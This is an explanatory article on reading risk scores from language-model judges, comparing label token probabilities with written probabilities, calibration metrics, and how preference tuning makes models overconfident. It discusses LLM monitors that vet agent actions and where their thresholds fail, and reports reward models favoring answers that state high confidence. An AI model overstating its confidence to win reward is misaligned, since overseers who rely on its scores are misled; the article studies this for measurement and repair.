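# Token-Probability and Verbalized Risk Scores from Language Models

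## Two ways to read a risk score from a language model

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers also use language models as judges that read a message, a reply, or an action proposed by a software agent and estimate how risky it is. This estimate, called a risk score, is a number from 0 to 1 meant to express how likely the item is to be unsafe, or how likely some outcome is to occur. The two common kinds are the token-probability score, which is the probability the model gives to a label such as "unsafe", and the verbalized score, which is the number the model writes when asked for one.

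In an invented example, an agent that manages a company's file server proposes to delete a folder of old backups because the disk is nearly full. Before the command runs, a second model judges whether the deletion is safe, based on the command and a listing of the folder. When the developer asks for one word, "safe" or "unsafe", the model assigns "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" a probability of 0.18. Dividing 0.60 by the sum of the two gives a risk score of 0.77. When the developer instead asks the same model for the probability that the deletion is unsafe, it writes "0.35". With a threshold of 0.5, the software would block the deletion if it used the first score and allow it if it used the second.

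### The probability of a label

At each step the model computes one raw number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Normally the software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and discards the distribution. To get a token-probability score, the software keeps the distribution at the position where the model is due to give its verdict.

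In the backup case, "unsafe" and "safe" together hold 0.78 of the probability. The other 0.22 sits on tokens that could also begin a reply, such as "This", "Deleting" or a line break. Dividing by the share that the two labels hold takes these out of the picture:

risk score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe)) = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.18) = 0.77

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, apply this formula to guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. They write it in terms of logits. The big sum in the softmax cancels, and for two labels what remains is

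risk score = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_unsafe − z_safe))

where z_unsafe and z_safe are the logits of the two labels. So the score depends only on the gap between two logits. That gap is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of 0.60 / 0.18, here about 1.20.

The division discards the total probability of the two labels. If the model had given "unsafe" 0.0060 and "safe" 0.0018, with over 99% of the probability on the opening of a refusal, the formula would still return 0.77. A developer who records only the ratio can't tell whether the model was likely to give a verdict or refuse, which is a good reason to log the sum of the two probabilities as well.

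The labels can also be answer letters instead of the words "safe" and "unsafe". In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) ask multiple-choice questions and compute P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) from the two answer letters. They ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results, because language models tend to favor an option based on its position.

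Spelling is a smaller problem. A vocabulary may contain "yes", "Yes" and " YES" (with a leading space) as separate tokens for the same verdict. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had models judge whether answers to mathematics problems were correct. They added up the probabilities of every token that spells YES, did the same for NO, and then renormalized. Careless matching can pick up unrelated words. A simple search of the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 model for tokens that begin with "no" returned 765, including " not" and " November". But exact and careless matching ranked the answers nearly the same way in all six experiments, because the model put so little probability on the stray tokens.

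Token-probability scores can rank cases correctly and still be too extreme, which is common in models further trained on instructions and human preferences. The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a single number T. With T = 2, the log-odds in the backup case fall from 1.20 to 0.60, and the score falls from 0.77 to about 0.65. With T = 0.5, the log-odds rise to 2.41 and the score rises to 0.92. The developer tries different values of T on labeled examples and keeps the one that makes the true labels most probable. Ideally, these examples come from the same kind of traffic the model will judge, but Liu and colleagues point out that a moderation team often has no labeled examples.

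For two labels, temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and moves every other score toward or away from 0.5, but never across it. It therefore preserves the verdicts and the order of the items. This makes it safe but also weak, since it can't correct a model that leans toward "unsafe" on everything it reads.

### The number the model writes

To get a verbalized score, the developer asks the model for a probability and reads it from the text of the reply. For the backup case, the prompt might describe the deletion and ask for the probability that it is unsafe, as a number between 0 and 1. A short program then extracts the number, and the developer has to decide how it should handle "35%", a bare "35", "somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4", and a reply with no number. Each of these choices affects the results. Even leaving out replies without a number can matter, since a model may omit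 the number specifically on the hard items.

Cruz and colleagues avoid most of the trouble by writing the start of the answer themselves. Their prompt asks for a probability "between 0 and 1", and they begin the model's answer with "0." so that it is likely to continue with digits. They then run the model twice and take the most likely numeric token each time. With this prefix, the score can never be exactly 1. The digits are also tokens with their own probabilities, so one could average over all the numbers the model might have written, which would make the two kinds of score less distinct.

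The idea of a verbalized probability goes back to *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022). The paper objects that the probability of a sentence mixes a model's confidence in a claim with its choice of words, whereas a person who calls a vaccine likely to work is expressing confidence about the vaccine. A model may be quite sure of a claim and still give each sentence that expresses it a low probability, because the probability is spread over the many ways to phrase it. This objection applies strongly to the probability of a free-form answer but much less to that of a label token, because the prompt has cut the possible wordings down to two.

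Lin and colleagues knew this, and tested a label score of that kind alongside the verbalized one on arithmetic questions, using GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. For the verbalized score, GPT-3 answered a question and then stated its confidence as a percentage. For the label score, which they call the indirect logit, GPT-3 answered and they measured the probability that it would follow the answer with the token "True". They fine-tuned the model for both on roughly 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, and also measured the probability that GPT-3 gave to its own answer without fine-tuning. They then tested on two different sets of questions, one with several right answers per question (name any prime number below 208) and the other with multiplication and division.

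They scored the results by mean squared error (the Brier score), which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. They report it in percent, and lower is better. On questions with several right answers, the verbalized score was clearly best at 22.0, against 33.7 for the "True" token and 37.4 for the probability of the answer itself. On multiplication and division, where a constant guess would have scored 15.3, the order reversed, with 15.5 for the verbalized score, 11.7 for the "True" token and 10.4 for the answer's own probability.

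In the first comparison of the two readings, neither was better overall. The comparison was also not quite even, because the two were trained on different labels. The verbalized score was trained on the share of questions of the same type that GPT-3 got right, which varies smoothly, while the "True" token was trained on whether each individual answer was right. Lin and colleagues also suspected that the fine-tuned model could write only percentages that had appeared in its training. The paper's lasting contribution was to show that a model can express a usable probability in words at all.

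A verbalized score can be a word instead of a number. In another version of the experiment, the model chose among five words running from "lowest" to "highest". Each word stood for a band of width 0.2, and the midpoint of the band became the score, so "medium" counted as 0.5. These words worked slightly less well than meaningless names for the same five bands.

### What the number is a probability of

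Suppose the model writes 0.35 for the deletion and the parser reads it correctly. The number could still mean any of four things, and the prompt often doesn't specify which.

A risk score may be the chance that a human rater would apply the label. If eight of ten reviewers would mark the deletion as unsafe because the agent didn't ask anyone first, the right score in this sense is 0.8, even if nobody ever misses the folder. Most moderation datasets consist of items labeled by annotators, so doing well on them is evidence that a score agrees with annotators.

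A risk score may be the chance that harm occurs. If one old backup folder in fifty contains something that somebody later needs, the right score is 0.02, and only a record of what happened afterwards can confirm it. Cruz and colleagues base their study on the fact that the description of a case usually doesn't settle how the case turns out. Of two folders with identical listings, one may be needed later and the other not. Even the best possible predictor would therefore give many low-confidence scores for outcomes, whereas it would give 0 or 1 for items on which all the raters agree. A model that tends to give extreme scores can look excellent when tested on such items and still predict outcomes badly.

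The score may measure the severity of the harm, which isn't a probability. Losing the only copy of the payroll records is much more severe than losing last year's lunch menus, whatever the chances. Someone who decides by expected loss needs probability and severity separately. A 2% chance of losing $500,000 is an expected loss of $10,000, and a 50% chance of losing $100 is an expected loss of $50, but a model asked "how risky is this, from 0 to 1?" may well give the second case the higher number. It may also blend probability and severity in proportions that nobody can recover afterwards.

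Finally, the number may be the model's confidence in its own verdict. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state this confidence, and Liu and colleagues measure it in guard models as the probability of the label the model chose. Confidence alone doesn't indicate whether an action is risky, because 0.90 can mean that the model is 90% sure the action is safe or 90% sure it is unsafe. With two labels, the risk score equals the confidence if the verdict is "unsafe" and 1 minus the confidence if the verdict is "safe".

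| Verdict | Verdict confidence | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| unsafe | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| unsafe | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| safe | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| safe | 0.90 | 0.10 |

A developer who skips the conversion and sorts a review queue by confidence will find the most plainly harmless actions at the top, alongside the worst ones. The conversion also assumes that the stated confidence is the probability that the label is right. This holds automatically for a token-probability score, because the chosen label is the likelier of the two and its renormalized probability can't fall below 0.5. A model that writes its confidence can give a number below 0.5. For example, the reply "unsafe, 30% confident" converts to a risk score of 0.30, which implies that the action is probably safe even though the model labeled it unsafe.

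### Measuring how good a score is

Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies: of all the items with a score of 0.7, 70% should turn out positive. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the items into bins by score, commonly ten of equal width, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of items in it:

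ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |observed frequency − average score|

A lower ECE is better, and zero is perfect. But papers differ in what they apply the formula to. Cruz and colleagues bin the risk score and compare it with how often the outcome occurred, while Liu and colleagues bin the verdict confidence and compare it with how often the verdict was right. The two versions can give different results for the same model. Suppose 100 actions have a risk score of 0.9 and all of them are unsafe, while another 100 have a risk score of 0.1 and 20 of them are unsafe. The risk score is 0.1 too low in both groups, so its ECE is 0.1. The verdict confidence is 0.9 for every action, and 180 of the 200 verdicts (90%) are right, so the ECE of the verdict confidence is zero.

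A score can also be well calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. Suppose a model gives each of 100 proposed actions a score of 0.75, and 75 of them are unsafe. It always predicts "unsafe" with 75% confidence and is right 75% of the time, so its ECE is zero under either version. But the scores can't help decide which actions to look at first, because they are all the same. More generally, as Cruz and colleagues point out, a constant score equal to the overall frequency is calibrated by definition.

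The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well scores rank items. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two unsafe actions have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two safe ones have 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four pairs of one unsafe and one safe action are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing and the constant model both have an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so temperature scaling doesn't change it for a two-label score. Dividing every score by ten wouldn't change it either, but would ruin the calibration.

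Comparing AUROCs also shows how much information the label probabilities hold beyond the verdict. Gulati and Wunder had Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, judge answers to grade-school math problems. Its YES or NO verdicts had an AUROC of 0.58, while the probability it gave to YES in the same run had an AUROC of 0.87.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) evaluates verdict confidence. It is the average of the error rates among the most confident verdict, the two most confident, the three most confident, and so on through all the verdicts. If four verdicts, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is about 0.15. If the wrong verdict came last, the AURC would be about 0.06. Lower is better, but the AURC depends on the number of errors as well as their order, so AURCs are best compared only between scores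 for the same set of verdicts. The constant model's AURC is 0.25, which is the overall error rate.

Recall at 1% false alarms is the metric closest to how a monitor is used in practice. It is the share of unsafe items the monitor catches when the threshold is set to flag at most 1% of safe items. With 1,000 safe actions and 100 unsafe ones, the monitor may raise ten false alarms, and if 62 unsafe actions score above the threshold, the recall is 62%. The limit has to be strict because unsafe actions are usually rare. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and ten are unsafe, even a 1% rate produces about 100 false alarms a day. The constant model has zero recall on this metric because any threshold that flags one action flags all of them.

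A high AUROC does not guarantee good recall at a strict threshold. Gulati and Wunder show why with a proof for a related case, in which reviewers can check only a fixed fraction of a model's answers. If π is the share of wrong answers, the share of errors caught, averaged over all review budgets from 0 to 100%, equals π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC. The AUROC therefore gives a review budget of 80% as much weight as one of 5%. Gulati and Wunder also compared the probability of YES with a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. For Gemma 3, the two had similar AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.88, but with a budget of 5%, the probability of YES caught 26% of the errors and the classifier caught 49%.

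Ties matter most near such cutoffs. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments, between 68% and 96% of the probabilities lay within 0.02 of either 0 or 1, but very few were tied at the 5% cutoff because they differed in later decimal places. A number between 0 and 1 written with two decimals can take at most 101 values. If a monitor gives 0.90 to thirty safe actions and to most of the unsafe ones, and the limit is ten false alarms, the threshold has to go above 0.90, and the monitor then misses most of the unsafe actions.

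### When the token probabilities are out of reach

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can read all of its logits, but customers of a commercial service see only what the company returns, which is often little or nothing.

The mildest restriction is a cap on how many log-probabilities a request can return. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, the limit is the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and any other token gets the placeholder value −9999.0. This has little effect on a question with two possible answers. Gulati and Wunder recomputed their scores using only the top 20 tokens, with a neutral 0.5 when neither verdict appeared among them. That happened for at most seven of 4,883 answers, and no AUROC changed by as much as 0.0001. When only one label is missing, its probability can't be higher than that of the twentieth token, which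 bounds the score tightly. But the cap loses the order among items that only the missing label's probability could have told apart.

Token-probability scores are harder to get from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning switched off, and requests can then keep those settings. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run without reasoning, so the strongest model in the family offers no token-probability score.

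Other companies restrict access to log-probabilities further. Anthropic offers a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface use its Claude models, but *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both log-probability fields as ignored. A program that requests them gets no error message and no probabilities. Google once published a tutorial on log-probabilities, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, with code that prints each token next to its most likely alternatives. On the company's developer forum, a user named J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but returned nothing with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash. The reply said that this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities.

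A crude substitute for reading the token probability is to ask for the verdict many times and count how often "unsafe" comes back. With a true probability of 0.77 and 20 repetitions, however, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.09, and each repetition costs as much as the first. For most users of these models, the practical choice is a verbalized score. Much of the evidence on token probabilities therefore comes from open models, which are usually smaller and older than the ones companies now use to judge their agents.

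## What preference fine-tuning does to both scores

Developers first produce a base model by training a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This training penalizes any mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the text. If 70% of the texts that begin a certain way continue with "unsafe", the average penalty is lowest when the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.70. Base models therefore tend to be well calibrated.

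Two later stages turn a base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to example requests. Preference fine-tuning then raises the probability of answers that people prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will choose, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Neither method penalizes a gap between the probabilities a model gives and how often the outcomes occur, and a short derivation shows how such a gap arises.

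### How the reward moves the log-odds

For a given prompt, the goal of RLHF is to find the probabilities π that maximize

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Here y is a possible reply, r(y) is its reward, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the model gave it before RLHF. The logarithm terms, summed over all replies, make up the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the tuned model moves away from the original. β sets how strongly training penalizes that divergence.

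At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't raise the total. The expression r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) must therefore have the same value for every reply. Setting its value for "unsafe" equal to its value for "safe" and rearranging gives

ln(π(unsafe) / π(safe)) = ln(π_ref(unsafe) / π_ref(safe)) + (r(unsafe) − r(safe)) / β

So the tuned log-odds are the old log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. DPO leads to the same rule because it treats β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) as the reward. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition in its DPO experiments.

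Suppose the model gave "unsafe" a score of 0.70 before tuning, and the reward gap divided by β is 2. Tuning adds 2 to the log-odds, raising them from ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85 to 2.85, so the score rises to about 0.95 without any new information about the case. With half the β and the same rewards, tuning would add 4 and the score would be 0.99.

The rule is exact only if the label is the whole reply and training has reached its optimum. When an explanation follows the label, the label's reward becomes an average over explanations, weighted toward those with the highest rewards. Real training also stops before the optimum, so the shift can be smaller than the rule predicts.

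The reward gap usually comes from people's choices between answers. Reward models are normally fitted so that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another is 1 / (1 + e^−gap). If 70% of raters prefer the verdict "unsafe" for some action, the gap is 0.85, the log-odds of 0.70. If the model also started at 0.70, its tuned log-odds are 0.85 × (1 + 1/β), which gives a score of 0.84 when β is 1 and 0.9999 when β is 0.1. At the lower β, a 70–30 split among raters produces a model that gives the majority's verdict almost every time. That is reasonable for an assistant, which has to give some answer, but the probability is no longer a usable estimate of how many raters would agree.

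### What one temperature can undo

In that last case, tuning multiplied the log-odds by 1 + 1/β. If it does the same on every item, dividing the tuned log-odds by T = 1 + 1/β restores the original scores exactly. Temperature scaling can undo a uniform multiplier of any size, as long as the software stores the probabilities with enough decimal places.

Fine-tuning can instead push every item toward one label by a constant amount. This could happen, for instance, if raters prefer a judge that errs on the side of caution, so that "unsafe" earns the same bonus on every item. The table shows four items after adding 2 to their log-odds and then applying the temperature that returns the 0.70 item to its original value.

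| Score before tuning | After adding 2 to the log-odds | After dividing by T = 3.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The repair restores only one of the four scores. No single temperature can restore them all, because dividing the log-odds by a temperature can't move a score across 0.5, and the item that started at 0.30 is now above 0.5. The right correction is to subtract 2 from the log-odds. Platt scaling can do this because it fits both a multiplier and an offset to the log-odds.

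The same limit applies to scores that a model writes. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) includes an extreme case, in which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave written scores on a dataset about the emotional tone of text. Their ECE was 0.624 before correction, 0.351 after temperature scaling and 0.005 after Platt scaling.

The Brier scores for the same case make this look less impressive. After temperature scaling, the Brier score was 0.251, almost the same as for a constant score of 0.5, so the fitted temperature had probably flattened nearly every score to 0.5. If so, the ECE of 0.351 implies an overall frequency of about 0.15 or 0.85, and a constant score equal to that frequency would have a Brier score of about 0.13. Platt scaling reached 0.130, about the same, so it apparently fixed the calibration of scores that barely distinguished one case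 from another.

### Probabilities before and after tuning

Experiments are needed to determine whether real tuning stretches the log-odds or pushes them. Cruz and colleagues compared base and tuned models on outcomes in census records, but most of the other evidence comes from quiz and exam questions, so it concerns confidence that an answer is correct rather than the risk of an action.

In an early study at Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave base models of up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability of each letter. The larger models were well calibrated, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration clearly worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

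Kadavath and colleagues ran what they call a quick experiment, repeating the measurement on versions of the models after RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness. The probabilities looked badly overconfident. Dividing the log-odds by 2.5 largely fixed this on three separate evaluations. That division lowers a two-option score of 0.95 to about 0.76. Since the same temperature worked for all three, the results suggest that the tuning had mostly stretched the log-odds. But the answers were labeled with letters, and there is no reason why rewarding helpful dialogue would favor the letter B. A judge that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" is more exposed to a constant shift toward one label, because raters can easily prefer one of those words. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't fix.

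The best-known illustration of the problem is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which test GPT-4 on the same multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. Each compares the probability GPT-4 gave an answer letter with the share of letters given that probability that were correct. The points lie close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration before post-training and clearly off it afterwards.

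Despite a plot like this, the tuned model may still be able to state the chance that its answer is right when asked. A student who thinks that B is 70% likely to be right will write B every time the question comes up, so an observer who counted the answers would conclude that the student was certain. Training for reward similarly pushes a model to give the likeliest answer every time, so its probability of writing B no longer estimates the chance that B is right.

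Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested this on five models trained with RLHF. They used 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ), and 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Most of the models were closed, so the researchers couldn't read token probabilities. Instead, they sampled ten answers to each question and used the most common answer's share of the ten as the model's probability. For the verbalized score, they asked the model for its best guess and the probability that it was correct. The table gives the ECE of the sampled probability, then the ECE of the verbalized one.

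| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.234 | 0.451 / 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.445 / 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.216 / 0.265 | 0.432 / 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 | 0.409 / 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.405 / 0.386 |

The stated probability had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons, though often not by much. The larger gains came from asking for four guesses with a probability for each and using the most likely one. This cut GPT-4's ECE on the science questions to 0.056, and across all five models, it gave a lower ECE than the sampled probability in 14 of 15 comparisons. GPT-4's stated probability was still better calibrated after temperature scaling. With a temperature fitted for each method, its ECE on the science questions was 0.165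 for the sampled probability and 0.084 for a single stated probability.

For Llama 2, the advantage depended on the metric. Tian and colleagues also reported 1 minus the AURC, where higher is better. Llama 2's stated probability scored 0.793 on the trivia questions, against 0.865 for the sampled probability, and 0.648 against 0.707 on the science questions. Its stated probabilities were better calibrated but worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Part of the gap in ranking may arise because the two methods don't always choose the same answer.

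The sampling also limits what the comparison can show about token probabilities. A share of ten samples moves in steps of 0.1, so it can't separate an answer with a probability of 0.97 from one with 0.9999. For the two Claude models, Tian and colleagues used the default sampling setting, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold 70% of the probability. Samples drawn this way agree with each other more often than samples from the full distribution would, which makes the models' token probabilities look more overconfident than they are.

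### Preference collapse and its repair

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the overconfidence to what they call preference collapse. When people prefer one answer to another 70% of the time, the tuned model gives the preferred answer more than 70% of the two answers' combined probability. The log-odds rule predicts this whenever β is below 1 and the model initially gives the two answers equal probability. They also claim that the effect carries over to questions outside the preference data, so that on a multiple-choice exam the tuned model concentrates its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

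The study measured this on four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, three tuned with DPO and one with RLHF, and compared two repairs. The first was temperature scaling, and the second was further fine-tuning on 3,000 exam questions, using the negative log probability of the correct letter as the loss. Base models are trained with the same kind of loss, so this fine-tuning pulls probabilities back toward frequencies.

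They also computed two versions of the ECE. The confidence ECE covers only the letter the model chose, while the per-option ECE compares the probability of each of the four letters with how often that letter was correct. A risk score is the probability of one fixed label, so the per-option ECE is the closer match. The table gives both for held-out questions from the same exams, listing the tuned model first, then temperature scaling, then further fine-tuning.

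| Model | Confidence ECE | Per-option ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B (DPO) | 0.195 / 0.113 / 0.024 | 0.095 / 0.034 / 0.058 |
| Vicuna 7B (RLHF) | 0.142 / 0.060 / 0.038 | 0.098 / 0.049 / 0.058 |
| OLMo 2 7B (DPO) | 0.156 / 0.067 / 0.054 | 0.087 / 0.036 / 0.080 |
| Mistral 7B (DPO) | 0.201 / 0.080 / 0.065 | 0.091 / 0.040 / 0.071 |

Xiao and colleagues emphasize the confidence ECE, which was lower with their fine-tuning every time, but plain temperature scaling gave the lower per-option ECE every time. But on a different exam that neither method had used, the fine-tuned models had the lower per-option ECE in three of four cases, and each method had the lower confidence ECE in two. Temperature scaling may be enough for a developer whose labeled examples match the traffic the model will receive. Fine-tuning looks more useful when the traffic will change.

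The fine-tuning also left accuracy intact or improved it slightly. Training on the text of the questions as well raised accuracy on the same exams much further, from 62% to 83% for the Llama model, but the model's confidence ECE was then 0.090 instead of 0.024. The proposed explanation is a theoretical accuracy threshold. Below it, a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, and above it, every gain in accuracy worsens calibration. Nobody knows where the threshold lies for a given model.

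Xiao and colleagues call the loss of calibration universal, but their experiments can't establish that because they picked these four models for their poor calibration. They left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B, which is also post-trained, because it showed decent calibration in their tests and they wanted a harder case.

### What reward models do to stated confidence

The log-odds rule also applies to numbers that a model writes. The two outputs compared can be "Confidence: 9" and "Confidence: 3" at the end of the same answer, instead of "unsafe" and "safe". If the reward model scores the 9 higher, and the difference in reward divided by β is 2, the odds of writing 9 over 3 grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. This example does not show whether reward models actually score higher stated confidence above lower.

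Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models favor answers that state high confidence. They took pairs of answers in which people had already marked one as better, and added a line stating confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, with numbers chosen at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently favored the high-confidence copy, even if people had rejected that answer. When the rejected answer had the high number and the better answer the low one, the reward models picked the rejected answer far more often than they did without the added line. A DPO-tuned model, which can serve as its own reward model, showed the same bias.

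On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, models' stated confidence was fairly spread out before preference tuning and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

The paper reports that RLHF makes calibration worse, but its results seem at first to contradict this. For Llama 3 8B, the ECE of stated confidence fell in nine of twelve tests after ordinary RLHF. For Mistral 7B, the changes were small and went in both directions.

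Higher accuracy explains most of the drop in ECE. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy gives the average confidence. On grade-school math problems with written reasoning, Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.437 and an accuracy of 0.548 before RLHF, which implies an average confidence of about 0.985. Afterwards, its ECE was 0.257 and its accuracy 0.739, which implies an average confidence of about 0.996. ECE fell because accuracy rose much more than confidence did. A drop in ECE after tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at estimating whether its answers are correct.

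In a cleaner test of the bias, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score and the reward model was unchanged, so the stated numbers affected the reward directly. With this training, Llama 3 8B stated nearly the same number every time on CommonsenseQA without written reasoning. Its implied average confidence rose from about 0.93 to about 0.997, and its AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.51.

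Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the answers people chose and low confidence on the ones they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward. It strips the confidence line, scores the bare answer, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores. The adjustment is

2 × (score − running average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

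An answer that scores 1 above the average with a stated confidence of 0.9 gains 0.8, and one that scores 1 below with the same confidence loses 0.8. On CommonsenseQA, this adjustment cut Llama 3 8B's ECE from 0.173 after ordinary RLHF to 0.046. AUROC barely changed, from 0.582 to 0.584, so the model learned to state lower confidence overall but hardly improved at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The adjustment also depends on the reward model's score for an answer, not on whether the answer is true.

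### Which stage of training does the damage

Preference fine-tuning usually comes after instruction tuning, so comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't show which stage harmed calibration. GPT-4's calibration plots have this problem. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines the stages separately and attributes the harm to instruction tuning.

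Zhu and colleagues started from LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, and measured token probabilities on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, completing facts from Wikipedia, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. Instruction tuning generally raised the ECE, and more passes through the data raised it further. The increase was largest with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had generated from a small number of human examples. It was smaller with a more varied set of conversations written by thousands of volunteers. They then trained the Alpaca model with RLHF for three passes and found no significant further increase.

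This doesn't contradict the findings of Leng and colleagues, who measured stated confidence, not token probabilities. It is some evidence against the idea that the reward is the main cause of extreme token probabilities. But the RLHF in this experiment was mild. Zhu and colleagues ran it with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains only a small set of added parameters, and their instruction-tuning runs showed that LoRA by itself prevents most of the loss of calibration. The preference rankings also came from GPT-4, not people. The experiment used a single 7-billion-parameter model that was already poorly calibrated, so we can infer little from it about how stronger RLHF would affect a well-calibrated one.

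A newer paper, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), suggests the opposite. It compares the base model Mistral 7B with an instruction-tuned version and a version that had DPO after instruction tuning. It groups sampled answers by meaning and checks whether the share of samples with a given meaning matches how often that meaning is right. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The paper's explanation is that next-token prediction and instruction tuning both use a proper loss, and DPO doesn't. A proper loss is one whose average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

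Both results can hold, because a proper loss pulls probabilities toward the frequencies in the training data, and those frequencies are a poor guide to anything else if the data are a narrow synthetic set that the model sees several times. When Zhu and colleagues trained on the volunteers' conversations, the ECE on exam questions improved during the first pass and got worse in later ones, which is consistent with overfitting. So instruction tuning can damage calibration when the data are bad, whereas the preference-tuning objective itself damages it unless β is large or the training is short. Someone choosing a judge model can't tell from its name whether either has happened, and has to measure the calibration of the particular version.

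### Training a model to state accurate confidence

If the trouble comes from a missing penalty, a developer can restore it by training the model on whether its stated numbers turn out right. Researchers have done this mainly with questions whose answers a program can check, so the models learn to state confidence in an answer rather than risk. The mathematics would be the same for a risk score, with "the action was unsafe" replacing "the answer was correct". The model would learn to match the labels, whether those came from annotators or from a record of what happened.

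Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the penalty to the token probabilities of the number itself. The model answers a question and then writes a confidence from 0 to 100. At the position of that number, the software reads the probability q_i of each of the 101 possible values and computes

loss = Σ q_i × (y − i/100)²

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. They call this the tokenized Brier score. Suppose the answer is wrong and the model has put 0.8 of its probability on "90" and 0.2 on "50". The loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.70. If all the probability were on "10", it would be 0.01.

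When answers are right with probability η, writing the number p gives an average penalty of η(1 − η) + (p − η)². Only the last term depends on p, so the penalty is lowest when p is the available number closest to η. The training therefore needs only a record of which answers were right, not an estimate of the true probability for each question. Earlier methods had to estimate a target first, as Lin and colleagues did when they trained GPT-3 on its success rate for each type of question.

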